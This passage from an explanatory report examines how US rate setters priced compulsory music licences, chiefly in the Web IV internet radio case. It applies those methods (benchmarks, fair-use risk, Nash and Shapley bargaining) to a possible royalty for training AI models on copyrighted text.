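When a service needs every catalogue, more sellers mean a higher total price, the opposite of what happens in an ordinary market. Listeners, services and the owners as a group all do worse than they would under a monopoly. In this example, two owners can charge $8 between them if the service needs both catalogues. If it needed only one, the owners would undercut each other until the price fell to their costs, which are zero here.

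### Effective competition

In Web IV the judges decided that their imagined market should not include this extra charge, and that the standard required an "effectively competitive" market. Strickler (2025) explains their reasoning in *Identifying an “Effectively Competitive” Market*. He is the Board's economist and co-wrote the decision, so the article is a good guide to why the judges ruled as they did, but not an independent assessment.

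The judges gave four reasons, including precedent and legislative history. The federal appeals court in Washington and the Librarian of Congress had both accepted that the Board could and should check whether a proposed rate came from a sufficiently competitive market. In the legislative history, Congress equated willing buyer/willing seller rates with reasonable rates, and the New York court that settles disputes over ASCAP and BMI fees had already interpreted a reasonable rate as the rate of a competitive market.

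The judges also looked to compulsory land purchase law, where courts use the same test. When a government needs ten adjoining plots for a road, the last owner to sell could hold out for far more than the plot would fetch on its own, because the other nine are useless without it. The judges saw the record companies' extra charge as the same kind of holdout value and excluded it.

The judges' remaining reason was that Congress had treated internet radio as a middle case between two other kinds of service. Ordinary AM and FM stations pay nothing for the recordings they broadcast, while on-demand services such as Spotify have no compulsory licence for recordings and must negotiate with each record company. The judges thought that copying the rate from either would defeat that arrangement.

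SoundExchange, which collects these royalties for record companies and performers, objected that no bright line separates an effectively competitive rate from any other. The judges replied that competition is a matter of degree, that the statute requires them to weigh competitive information, and that the parties had given them detailed facts to weigh.

Their target rate still reflected the bargaining power each large record company gets from owning a big, popular catalogue, since nobody had shown that this power came from improper conduct. They excluded only the power that comes from several companies each being essential. In the example above, the effectively competitive price would lie between zero and the monopolist's $6, but it can't be calculated more precisely from the figures given.

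To find the point, the judges relied on evidence about steering, the practice of playing one company's songs a little more often in return for a lower rate. Pandora ran a thirteen-week experiment in 2014 that randomly assigned listeners to hear 15 or 30 per cent more or fewer songs from one of the three large companies. A change of 15 per cent had no statistically significant effect on how long people listened, but a change of 30 per cent did. So Pandora needed every catalogue but could shift some plays between them, and the threat of doing so would push prices down. The judges took 12 per cent off the subscription rate derived from SoundExchange's evidence to reflect this.

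SoundExchange said a large company would defeat steering by threatening to withdraw its whole catalogue, forbidding steering in its contracts, or demanding a lump sum in advance. Once a service has paid the lump sum, further plays of that company's songs are free, so no rival can win plays by offering a discount. The judges barred all three tactics from the hypothetical market because they thought the tactics depended on the power they were trying to exclude.

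The appeals court upheld the decision in full in 2018, but SoundExchange had a point. The statute mentions a marketplace without saying that it must be competitive, and in the real on-demand market many willing buyers and sellers agree on prices that the judges consider too high. The judges answered that they had to imagine a different market, the one for internet radio, but that leaves them to decide how competitive it would have been. In Web IV they could do this with some discipline because Pandora had run an experiment. Without that kind of evidence, a rate setter applying the standard would know which way to adjust a price but not by how much.

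### Pricing for access instead

Copying a market is not the only way to price a compulsory licence. Until 2018 the Board set song royalties under section 801(b) of the Copyright Act, which listed four objectives:

- to make as many works as possible available to the public
- to give the owner a fair return and the user a fair income
- to reflect what each side contributes, including creative work, technology, investment and risk
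- to minimise disruption to the industries involved

Songwriters and publishers believed that these objectives held royalties down and welcomed the change to the market standard. *Something Old, Something New* (Abowd, 2021) compares a case under each standard and concludes that the change favours songwriters, but less certainly than they hoped, because the two kinds of case are mostly alike. Abowd worked for a music publisher when he wrote it, so he had no obvious reason to play down the gain. The first streaming case after the change ended in a settlement, so the judges did not have to test his forecast.

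The legal scholar Jacob Victor regrets the change. In *Reconceptualizing Compulsory Copyright Licenses* (2020), he argues that for a century of American music licensing, Congress and its rate setters deliberately held down what copyright owners earned so that new ways of delivering music, from the player piano to digital radio, could reach the public. He argues that the usual case for compulsory licences, that they save transaction costs, doesn't explain this practice, because it implies that the rate should match the price the parties would have negotiated. He compares the practice with fair use, which he describes as in some respects a compulsory licence at a price of zero. Courts grant fair use for one use at a time, whereas a rate setter can strike a similar balance for a whole industry and still have owners paid something.

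This argument carries over to training data only in part. A player piano brought the songwriter's own song to more people, but a language model rarely gives people the novels and articles it was trained on. It gives them a tool for writing, translating and answering questions. That tool may be worth more to them than the originals, but a low royalty would then subsidise it at the authors' expense rather than spread their work. The objective of minimising disruption also doesn't clearly favour a high or a low royalty, since a high one could disrupt developers and a low one could disrupt publishers.

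One advantage of the older standard was that a rate setter who wanted to favour a new technology could say so openly and give reasons, which the losing side could dispute. Under the market standard, a similar preference can enter through assumptions about who is in the imagined market and what they are allowed to do there, and those assumptions matter a great deal for training data.

### Who would trade in a market for training data

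Under the Board's method, the buyers would be developers with no compulsory licence, the sellers would be copyright owners free to refuse, and the product would be permission to train on all of an owner's works. Robertson's complaint applies here because the largest developers have billions of dollars in revenue and a new company may have none.

Whether a developer must have a particular catalogue then decides how the sellers behave. For general text the answer is usually no, because most works have close substitutes. The rate setter would find little complementary oligopoly to remove, and the danger runs the other way. If any nine of ten newspaper groups would be enough, the developer can tell each of them that it is dispensable and offer each very little, even though it could not do without all ten. A rate based on competition between interchangeable owners could come out close to zero.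 (Economists have other ways of valuing a group whose members are individually replaceable, such as the Shapley value.)

Collecting societies would change this. Under India's plan, a single body would represent the owners of all text. In the streaming services example, joint selling by two essential owners lowers the price from $8 to $6, but joint selling by two interchangeable owners raises it from zero to $6. A rate setter who imagined newspapers selling separately would reach a very different price from one who imagined them selling through a society, and the willing buyer/willing seller standard doesn't specify which to assume. American practice in music offers little help because each record company already negotiates for a huge catalogue.

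A recent case suggests that even some specialised catalogues may be less essential than they look. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine for American case law that would answer questions in plain language. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a legal question with passages from court decisions. They based the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, the research service owned by Thomson Reuters. According to the appeals court's opinion by Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the headnotes offered "an easy way" to frame the questions. Ross already had about ten million court decisions that nobody owned and could have paid lawyers to write questions from scratch, so the headnotes were worth at most the time and money they saved it.

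The case also shows that a willing seller may not exist. Ross advertised itself as a replacement for Westlaw, and some law firms switched. If a licence for the headnotes would have saved Ross $5 million but cost Thomson Reuters $20 million in lost customers (invented figures), no price would have suited both. A rate setter would still have to choose one.

### The option of training without a licence

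A webcaster in the judges' hypothetical market can buy a licence or go without the music. An American AI developer can also train on the works without a licence and rely on fair use if the owners sue, which limits what it will pay.

Let q be the chance that a court would find the training lawful, L the amount the developer would owe if it lost, and K its legal costs. A developer that refuses the licence and trains anyway pays K whatever happens, and owes L with probability 1 − q. On average it expects to lose

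(1 − q)L + K

and it will pay no more than that for a licence. With L at $1 billion and K at $50 million, the ceiling is $550 million if the developer has an even chance of winning. If q is 0.9, the ceiling drops to $150 million. Each percentage point on the chance of winning takes $10 million off the price. Even a developer certain to win would pay up to $50 million to avoid the lawsuit.

The owners can make the same calculation. If suing would also cost them $50 million, they expect to gain $450 million from a lawsuit at even odds and $50 million when the developer has a 90 per cent chance of winning. The two sides would settle for between $450 million and $550 million in the first case, and between $50 million and $150 million in the second. These figures do not depend on the quality of the books or articles.

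The ceiling on the price is the smaller of two amounts, what the works would add to the developer's profits and the expected cost of a lawsuit. If a catalogue would add only $200 million to profits, the ceiling at even odds is $200 million, because the developer would leave the catalogue out rather than pay $550 million for it. A cautious developer might pay somewhat more than the expected cost of a lawsuit to remove the risk of a ruinous judgment.

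That risk can be very large. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works. For works registered in time, American law lets an owner claim at least $750 per infringed work without proving loss. If all 10.8 million works qualified separately, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. The real figure could be much lower, since a court may count all the articles in a newspaper issue as a single work.

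### Where the American cases stand

American judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use. In the training cases, the two most disputed factors are the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. A use with a new purpose, which courts call transformative, is more likely to be fair.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training large language models on books was fair use. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) reports that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a central library was not. Anthropic later settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta. But he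 thought authors could defeat fair use in other cases by proving market dilution, meaning that a model trained on their books had flooded the market with competing ones. The authors suing Meta had not produced evidence of this.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case" because Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with their owner.

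In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a group of rightsholders, Madigan (2026) takes the ruling as a warning to companies such as OpenAI. Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, says in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be worded in very few ways. The ruling is probably narrower than Madigan's title suggests. Ross's system generated no text and only returned passages from court decisions, and few publishers can show that a chatbot was built to replace their particular product. But developers can no longer assume that appeals courts will treat AI training as a special case.

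The largest case is still undecided. It combines the lawsuits of the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The parties asked him in September to rule on fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

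The US government has sided with OpenAI. On 1 September the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) urged Judge Stein to hold that training on copyrighted text is fair use. The department argues that a model uses text to learn statistical patterns, a different purpose from informing or entertaining a reader. It adds that licence fees would leave training to the largest technology companies, since only they might have the capital to pay, and would mainly benefit established media companies with large archives. Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, reports that the department called Chhabria's dilution theory "deeply flawed" and gave no weight to the contrary views of the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, whom the administration had tried to dismiss.

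The Justice Department's statement of interest does not bind the court, as the law firm Revera points out in *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case*. It also doesn't seem to reflect a position worked out across the government, since Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that it took key agencies by surprise. The argument about capital is strong against lump-sum fees but weak against a royalty on revenue, like the one India's committee proposes. The department took no position on whether licensing on this scale was feasible, so its filing offers no evidence on whether a compulsory licence could work.

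So q differs between developers. It is probably high for a general model trained on books that the developer bought, and lower for a specialised product that competes with its own sources. A developer that trained on pirated copies faces a separate claim over how it got them. A single national rate would have to average over these situations. It could also go out of date within weeks, because a ruling from Judge Stein or a higher court could change q substantially during a five-year term.

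### Whether the imagined buyer may claim fair use

A rate setter for training would have to decide whether the buyers in its hypothetical market can refuse to pay and rely on fair use. Developers would say they can. Real buyers have this option, and a price that ignored it would give owners more than they could have gotten by bargaining.

Owners would reply that a legislature which creates a training royalty has already decided that developers must pay. American patent law supports them. When judges work out what an inventor and an infringer would have agreed, they assume that the patent is valid and that the infringer needed a licence, although real negotiators would have had doubts about both. On that approach q is zero, and with the figures above the ceiling rises sevenfold, from $150 million to $1.05 billion, or to the value of the works if that is lower.

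Whether the price should reflect fair use also depends on what the licence is for. If its purpose is to pay authors for something developers can already do lawfully, a price that reflects fair use or fair dealing would be very low and would defeat the scheme. India would be in this position if a final ruling followed the Delhi High Court's preliminary view. If the licence instead replaces a right to refuse that owners have, leaving fair use out gives them something closer to what they lost. If the legislature does not state the purpose, the rate setter has to guess how the courts would have ruled. In the United States the Board must follow the Register's answer on new questions of law, so Perlmutter could have to make that guess, and her office and the Justice Department disagree about the answer.

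According to the Justice Department's filing, the White House has encouraged Congress to consider a law that would enable collective licensing for rightsholders without settling when developers need a licence. Owners could then bargain as a group, and any developer could still refuse to buy a licence. But the existence of the licences might weaken a developer's legal case for refusing. In 1994 the federal appeals court in New York, whose decisions bind Judge Stein, rejected Texaco's claim that photocopying journal articles for its scientists was fair use, partly because the company could easily have bought a licence.

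Developers have signed all their American training licences so far without knowing how the courts would finally rule, so the prices include a discount for the chance that no licence was necessary. A rate setter who used one of those prices in a compulsory payment scheme would also carry over the discount.

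## Choosing a benchmark: the dispute over which deals are comparable

Rate setters usually start from a benchmark, a real agreement from a comparable market, and adjust it for whatever differs. All the main parties did this in Web IV, the case over internet radio rates for 2016 to 2020, yet the highest proposal for 2016 was five times the lowest. The rates below are in cents per play.

| | Free services with advertising | Subscription services | Benchmark |
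|---|---|---|---|
| SoundExchange | 0.25 | 0.25 | What on-demand services pay record companies |
| Pandora | 0.11 to 0.12 | About 0.22 | Its own deal with independent record companies |
| iHeart | 0.05 | 0.05 | Its own deal with Warner |
| The judges | 0.17 | 0.22 | Parts of all three |

On ten billion plays, SoundExchange's rate would bring in $25 million and iHeart's $5 million. (iHeart owns a large chain of American radio stations and streams them online.)

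### The on-demand ratio

SoundExchange's economist, Daniel Rubinfeld, started from on-demand services such as Spotify. No compulsory licence covers the recordings they play, so their contracts with record companies contain negotiated prices. But an on-demand listener can choose every song and an internet radio listener can't, so Rubinfeld had to scale the price down. As Strickler describes the method, A is the average price of an on-demand subscription, B the royalty an on-demand service pays, C the average price of an internet radio subscription and D the unknown royalty for internet radio. Rubinfeld assumed that

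A / C = B / D

This means record companies take the same share of the subscription price from both kinds of service. On-demand subscriptions cost about twice as much, so A/C came to 2.0 and the internet radio royalty should be half the on-demand royalty. His answer of 0.25 cents implies an on-demand royalty of about 0.5 cents a play.

The assumption is based on how a profit-seeking seller would behave. If a record company earned 60 cents of each dollar that listeners spent on on-demand subscriptions but only 40 cents of each dollar they spent on internet radio, it would hold out for a larger share from internet radio until the two shares were equal. A Warner executive testified that the company aimed for a similar share of revenue from all such services. But the reasoning works only if a dollar spent on internet radio would otherwise have gone to an on-demand subscription.

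One of SoundExchange's own witnesses showed that this was false for free services. Daniel McFadden, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on how people choose between products, surveyed listeners on what they would pay for features such as better sound or no advertising. He found two groups, people willing to pay something for streaming and people unwilling to pay anything. An average hides this split. If half of listeners would pay $10 a month and the other half nothing, the average is $5, which matches neither group.

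Other evidence supported this view. In one survey, 79 per cent of respondents were unlikely to pay for a subscription, and an internal Warner strategy document described advertising-funded services as mostly bringing in additional listeners. Many of Pandora's listeners had come from AM and FM radio, which pays record companies nothing. When one of these people listens to Pandora, the record companies do not lose a subscription, so the subscription price is a poor guide to what they would charge for the play.

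The judges therefore rejected Rubinfeld's ratio for free services and accepted it for subscription services, where both sets of customers pay and the services compete for them.

### Pandora's deal with the independents

Pandora's evidence was a contract it had signed in 2014 with Merlin, an agency that negotiates for thousands of independent record companies. Merlin's members accepted less per play than the rates then in force, and in return Pandora promised to play their music more often.

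The actual terms are confidential, so Strickler uses invented figures. In his example, Merlin's members start with 1,000 plays at 0.20 cents each, which brings them $2.00. Pandora then offers them 15 per cent more plays in return for a 10 per cent lower rate, so they get 1,150 plays at 0.18 cents, or $2.07. Pandora used to pay $2.30 for 1,150 plays, 150 of which were of other companies' artists, so it saves 23 cents. Strickler puts the saving at 3 cents because he applies the discount only to the extra plays, although it covers all 1,150. The other record companies lose the 30 cents they earned from the 150 plays.

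SoundExchange objected that a service could not offer such a deal to every record company, because promising each of them 50 per cent more plays would mean promising 150 per cent of its airtime. The judges accepted the arithmetic but thought the objection overlooked competition. Once one company can win plays by cutting its price, the others have to cut theirs to keep the plays they already have, and the shares may end up roughly where they began, at a lower price. An executive from a Merlin record company, called as a witness by SoundExchange, testified that the company had joined the deal partly as a defence, because Pandora might sign similar deals with others.

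It was harder to establish whether this could happen to the three large companies. Pandora's experiment had found no measurable change in listening when one company's plays changed by 15 per cent. For a company with a fifth of all plays, that is about one song in thirty. Listening did change at 30 per cent, so the judges used the version of Pandora's benchmark that assumed a 15 per cent shift.

But the experiment had varied only how often Pandora played a record company's music. It showed that Pandora could threaten to play a large company's music less, but not how much of a discount the threat would win, because the rates Pandora paid had stayed the same. Pandora's finance chief testified that a large company would want more than Merlin's members had accepted. The judges concluded that the Merlin deal was good evidence of rates for independent companies on free services, but was not enough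 by itself to set rates for other companies or services.

### The shadow of the set rate

The statutory rate influences any deal between a webcaster and a record company, since the webcaster has no reason to pay more and the record company can refuse a discount and still collect the full rate. Lawyers and economists in these cases call this influence the rate's shadow.

SoundExchange said two rates had influenced the Merlin deal: the statutory rate and the lower settlement rate that services such as Pandora had been allowed to pay since 2009. Congress had barred the settlement as evidence in later cases, so SoundExchange argued in its brief that it could not effectively cross-examine witnesses about how the settlement had influenced the Merlin talks. *Competition, Regulation, and Market-Based Prices in Copyright Rate Setting*, a post on Project DISCO, a technology trade association's blog,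 replied that SoundExchange had asked for market prices until a market price came in below the statutory rate. It argued that counting only deals above the statutory rate would make that rate a price floor.

The judges answered that Merlin's members had been free to stay on the old rates and had expected to earn more under the new contract. This shows that the discount was voluntary, but it doesn't remove the set rate's influence on the price. On Strickler's figures, a company offered 15 per cent more plays gains from any discount of less than 13 per cent, whatever the starting rate. It should accept anything above about 0.174 cents if the set rate is 0.20 cents, and anything above about 0.348 cents if the set rate is 0.40 cents. The deal is therefore good evidence that competition lowers the price, but much weaker evidence about the starting price.

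iHeart tried to get out of the shadow altogether. Its contract with Warner kept the statutory rate for the number of plays Warner would have had anyway and charged far less for additional plays. iHeart's economists argued that the statutory rate had influenced only the ordinary plays, so the extra ones revealed the true market price. That came to 0.05 cents.

The judges rejected this completely. iHeart could not have bought the cheap plays without paying for the ordinary ones, and the calculation effectively priced most of Warner's music at zero. SoundExchange compared it to saying an ice cream costs six cents because a shop sells one for $1 and two for $1.06. The judges instead divided everything iHeart expected to pay Warner by all the plays it expected to get. If it paid 0.20 cents each for 1,000 ordinary plays and 0.05 cents each for 100 extra ones (invented figures again), the average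 would be 0.186 cents. Unlike the Merlin deal, that average gave the judges a price from a large company that had competed for plays.

The on-demand contracts had the opposite fault. The statutory rate did not influence them, but their prices included the extra amount that the large companies can charge when a service needs all of their catalogues, and the judges had decided to exclude that amount. Every benchmark in the case had at least one of these two faults.

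### How the judges combined the evidence

For free services, the judges weighted the Warner rate at 65 per cent, to match the large companies' share of plays, and the Merlin rate at 35 per cent, which gave 0.17 cents. Both rates are confidential, so nobody outside the case can repeat the calculation. If Merlin's rate was 0.12 cents, for example, Warner's must have been about 0.20.

For subscription services, the judges took Rubinfeld's 0.25 cents and subtracted 12 per cent for the competition that steering would bring, which gave 0.22 cents. Pandora's economist had separately reached almost the same figure, and the judges concluded from this that no further correction was needed. The 12 per cent is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from evidence about steering whose terms are also secret, and the judges applied it to subscription services because they reasoned that those services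 can steer too.

The judges explained that both sides' analyses could seem correct because "they each reflected only a portion of the marketplace", so the result is not a simple compromise. Rubinfeld's method was sound for listeners who pay, and Pandora's evidence was sound for independent record companies on free services, but each side applied its analysis to the whole market.

A single decision also raised rates for some services and lowered them for others. The rate fell by about a quarter for a free service that had paid the statutory 0.23 cents. Pandora and other services under the settlement had paid 0.14 cents in 2015, so their rate for free listening rose by about a fifth. Hedgeye's investor note *Web IV ≠ Powder Keg* called the decision a "massive reset" from the previous statutory rates but described Pandora's increase as manageable.

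### Web V and Web VI

The judges also decided the next case, Web V, themselves. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings* (2021) set the 2021 rates at 0.26 cents for subscription services and 0.21 cents for free ones. Inflation adjustments raised them to 0.32 and 0.25 cents by 2025.

SoundExchange and the National Association of Broadcasters settled part of Web VI, the proceeding to set rates for 2026 to 2030. They agreed that the rate for free online streams by commercial AM and FM stations would be 0.28 cents in 2026, rising by 0.01 cents a year to 0.32 cents in 2030. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings* (2026) adopted the settlement after no participant objected. The judges called adopting it "principally a ministerial function" and did not find that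 a willing buyer would pay 0.28 cents. The settled rate reflects what each side expected a ruling to cost it, so it was also influenced by the rate-setting process.

Other commercial webcasters, including Pandora, did not settle, and the judges had not set their rates when the term began. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Public Notice and Order 58 Regarding Issuance of Initial Determination* (2025) attributed the delay to the government shutdown of October and November 2025 and the change of chief judge. SoundExchange's *2026 Commercial Webcaster Memo* (2025) told these services to keep paying the 2025 rates until the judges ruled, when they would receive a refund or a further bill. A developer training under a government-set royalty could face the same uncertainty, and because it trains a model once, it could not adjust its use afterwards as a radio service can.

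### Licences that a rate setter could use for training

A rate setter for training data would have more contracts to choose from than the judges had in Web IV, but those contracts are less alike. The table lists some well-known ones, along with a price list and a lawsuit settlement that owners are likely to cite. Most date from 2024 and 2025, but Shutterstock signed its deals in the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported the News Corp and New York Times prices, and Reuters reported those for Reddit and Shutterstock.

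| Works and buyer | Price | Length | New material? | Use in the model's answers | Past claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins books, Microsoft | $5,000 a title, half of it for the author | 3 years | No, older non-fiction | Limits on verbatim quotation | None reported |
| News Corp newspapers, OpenAI | More than $250 million, partly as credit for OpenAI's products | 5 years | Yes | Yes | None reported |
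| New York Times, Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | Several years | Yes | Summaries and short excerpts | None reported |
| Reddit posts, Google | About $60 million a year | 2 to 3 years | Yes, continuously | Yes | None reported |
| Shutterstock pictures and video, four large technology companies | $25 million to $50 million each at first | Not public | Not public | Not public | None reported |
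| Universal's music, Udio | Not public | Not public | Not public | Users' songs must stay inside Udio | Settled a lawsuit |
| GEMA's price list for AI music services | 30 per cent of net revenue | While the licence runs | Yes | Further payment when others use the generated music | Not covered |
| *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic | $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book | No future licence | No | Claims over output remain open | Only past claims |

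The prices paid for newspapers and for Reddit cover at least two products, training and the use of current content in answers. A developer needs today's news to answer questions about today, whether or not it trains on it, and the right to show a summary with a link is valuable in the way a reprint licence is. Training on the archive could account for most of News Corp's $250 million or very little of it. Rubinfeld's adjustment for song choice offers a way to separate the value of training from the rest. If a publisher sold training alone for $4 million and training with display for $10 million (invented figures), the rate setter could treat 40 per cent of the price of other publishers' combined deals as payment for training. This would require a publisher that had sold both kinds of deal, or two closely matched publishers that had each sold one.

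The News Corp price also includes credit for OpenAI's own services, which costs OpenAI less than cash. In Web IV, the judges left out other benefits that the parties claimed were in the iHeart contract because the parties did not prove what they were worth in money. If a rate setter left out the credits too, it would understate what News Corp received, but counting them at list price would overstate what OpenAI gave up.

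The length of a licence matters differently for AI training than for radio. When a webcaster's licence ends, the webcaster stops playing the recordings and paying for them. A model trained in the first month of a licence still works after the licence ends, unless the contract requires the developer to retire it. The three-year HarperCollins licence therefore probably gave the developer more than three years of use, so dividing its price by three would not give a sensible annual rate.

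Most of these sellers can sell the same works again. Reddit signed with OpenAI three months after its deal with Google became public, and Shutterstock sold to Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta. Non-exclusive deals like these are more useful as benchmarks because a compulsory licence is also non-exclusive. A rate setter would have to subtract from the price of an exclusive deal whatever the buyer paid to keep its rivals out.

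In 2024 GEMA, the German collecting society for composers and lyricists, published terms asking AI music services for 30 per cent of their revenue. This is an asking price, so it shows what a willing seller wants, not that anyone will pay it. It covers only the songs, and the owners of the recordings would want their own share. The rate also can't be extended to every kind of work a general model uses, because if the owners of text, pictures and film each asked for 30 per cent of the model's revenue alongside the composers, the total would be 120 per cent.

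Rubinfeld's ratio is difficult to use here because it needs two separately priced products. A developer sells one subscription that covers coding, translation and questions about the news, so there is no separate price for the part that newspapers contributed to. Pandora's approach suits AI training better because a developer can train on more of a cheaper publisher's text and less of a more expensive one's. For ordinary prose, it can probably shift the mix by far more than 15 per cent before users notice.

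### What the Bartz settlement priced

The largest figure for books comes from the Bartz settlement, which paid $1.5 billion over about 480,000 pirated books, or a little over $3,000 each. An authors' group might naturally offer that as the price of training on a book, but this would misread the settlement, which was over piracy.

But after the judge's fair use ruling, only the claim over the pirated copies remained, for which an award could run from $750 a book to $150,000 for wilful infringement. The settlement came to about four times the minimum. That amount reflected the risk of a trial, and it would probably have been much the same if the books had been twice as useful to the model. The settlement also didn't give Anthropic a licence to train on the books in future.

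The same case contains a much lower price. Anthropic had also bought and scanned millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, and the judge ruled this lawful. Developers could argue that the going rate for training on a book is the price of a used copy plus the cost of scanning it, perhaps $10 or $20. Owners would answer that one district judge's view of fair use isn't a market price, and other courts may disagree. Still, a rate setter would have three candidates for the price of one book, $5,000, $3,000 and perhaps $15, all based on real payments.

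### Two prices per word

The spread among the deals is easier to see in a common unit. An 80,000-word HarperCollins title at $5,000 comes to 6.25 cents a word.

Reddit's 2024 share prospectus counted more than one billion posts and 16 billion comments. If they average 30 words each, which is a guess, the site held about 510 billion words. Google's three-year contract at $60 million a year totals $180 million, or about 0.035 cents a word. The true figure is lower, because Google also gets everything that people write on Reddit during the contract.

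Now apply both to ten trillion words, a little less than FineWeb, a public collection of English web text for training language models.

| Benchmark | Price per word | Price for ten trillion words |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | 6.25 cents | $625 billion |
| Reddit and Google | 0.035 cents | $3.5 billion |

The two prices differ by a factor of nearly 180, compared with five in Web IV. Nobody would pay the higher price, which treats the web as 125 million works of non-fiction, each as carefully edited as a HarperCollins book and each bought at the per-work price of a small, selected batch. The lower price assumes that a specialist journal and a joke on a forum are worth the same per word, though it might look reasonable.

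iHeart got a figure that was far too low by applying the price of a few extra plays to all of Warner's plays. Multiplying the book price by the size of the web gives a figure that is far too high, because it applies the price of a few good books to everything. In both cases the price depends on the quantity. The judges in Web IV dealt with this by using the average price over a whole deal of roughly the right size. Google's contract with Reddit is the closest equivalent for web text because it covers the entire site. However, Reddit is a single company that could cut off access, and most of the people who wrote the posts got no share of the money.

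Setting the rate as a percentage of revenue, as in India's plan, would avoid counting words, but the rate setter would still need a comparable deal to decide whether the percentage should be 1 or 10.

### Secret terms

Most of what the public knows about these contracts comes from newspapers and company filings, which usually give a total and leave out the conditions that explain it. In Web IV, the judges read the confidential Merlin and Warner contracts in full and kept the terms out of their published decision. A rate setter with the same power to order disclosure could do this for OpenAI's contracts, but one without it would have to rely on whichever deals the parties chose to show.

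Secrecy does more harm after the decision than before it. A blogger or small developer bound by a rate of 0.17 cents, or its equivalent for text, can't check the arithmetic or whether the benchmark resembles their own case. Publishing averages over several contracts would help, but only in a field with enough contracts that nobody could work out the terms of any single one.

### Owners who never got a deal

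The contracts come from owners who were able to get one, such as News Corp, Reddit and HarperCollins. These companies have large collections, legal departments and the means to sue a developer or block its software from their sites. A benchmark based on their contracts will tend to be too high for an owner whose work is ordinary and easy to replace.

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that the judges in Web IV faced the same difficulty. Merlin's members were less essential to Pandora than Universal was, so the judges priced the two groups separately and weighted the rates by plays. A rate setter for training could use book deals for books and news deals for news. It could also apply a discount to correct for the bias, though it would need evidence for the discount's size.

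Signed contracts also bias the benchmark downward, because they leave out owners who thought the developer's offer was too low. The New York Times had been suing OpenAI for more than a year when it signed with Amazon. If it asked OpenAI for more than OpenAI would pay, no contract records that price. Developers would say such owners should be left out, because a seller whose price no buyer accepts isn't part of a market of willing buyers and sellers. But some of them may have refused because they expected to win in court, which is a view about the law and not about what their articles are worth.

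A planned scheme can also distort the deals made before it starts. According to Project DISCO, other rightsholders openly criticised Merlin because its low price might become a benchmark. A newspaper group that is considering a cheap licence while its government drafts a training royalty has the same reason to refuse. A developer has reason to sign a few cheap contracts and put off the expensive ones. Australia's publishers and developers are in this position now. A rate setter could use only contracts signed before the government announced its plans, but in a market this young those prices may already be out of date, and they were agreed when the law was even less settled.

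Even this remedy stops working once the first rate takes effect, because that rate influences every later contract. In Web IV, there was at least a neighbouring on-demand market with no compulsory licence. A universal training licence such as India's would leave no equivalent market for text inside the country, so the rate setter would have to look abroad. Open Future's exemption for paywalled works would preserve a separate market, but only for owners who can charge for access.

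For most people whose writing is on the web, a rate setter has no comparable deal to adjust. Nobody has ever signed a training contract for one blog, and the Reddit price reflects a company's control over millions of people's posts. To price a blog, the rate setter has to estimate what the blogger and an AI company would have agreed to.

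## Modelling the bargain when no comparable deal exists

A rate setter with no comparable deal can model the negotiation instead. It estimates what the parties could earn together and what each would have if the talks failed, then applies a rule for sharing the gain from a deal. Economists mostly use Nash bargaining for two parties and the Shapley value for three or more.

The mathematician John Nash published his rule in 1950. Suppose two parties can make a total of V by agreeing, and would otherwise have a and b. Nash's solution is the split x + y = V that makes the product (x − a)(y − b) as large as possible. Each party gets its fallback plus half of what is left over, so

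x = a + (V − a − b)/2

Nash proved that his bargaining solution is the only rule that meets a few reasonable conditions, including that the parties waste nothing and that parties in identical positions get equal shares.

For example, an archive of medical articles would add $10 million to a developer's profits. Without a deal, the developer could commission similar articles and still gain $6 million, and the archive would keep $1 million of subscriptions that it would otherwise lose to the AI model. A deal would therefore make the two sides $3 million better off in total. The price is $2.5 million, which is the archive's $1 million plus half of the $3 million. If the developer had no substitute, the price would be $5.5 million.

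Splitting the gain equally is also an assumption. Economists can give the more patient or skilful side a larger share, but the best evidence of how much larger comes from real deals, which the rate setter lacks.

### The Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 that works for any number of parties. To apply it, one lists every order in which the parties could join the venture one at a time. In each order, a party's contribution is the amount its arrival adds to the total value. Its Shapley value is the average of its contributions over all the orders.

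Suppose a developer and two catalogues, A and B, can create a value of 10. The catalogues create nothing without the developer. The three parties can join in six orders, and in each order the value rises from 0 to 10 when one of them joins. The table shows which party that is for each order.

| Order of joining | If either catalogue is enough | If the developer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, A, B | A | B |
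| Developer, B, A | B | A |
| A, developer, B | Developer | B |
| B, developer, A | Developer | A |
| A, B, developer | Developer | Developer |
| B, A, developer | Developer | Developer |

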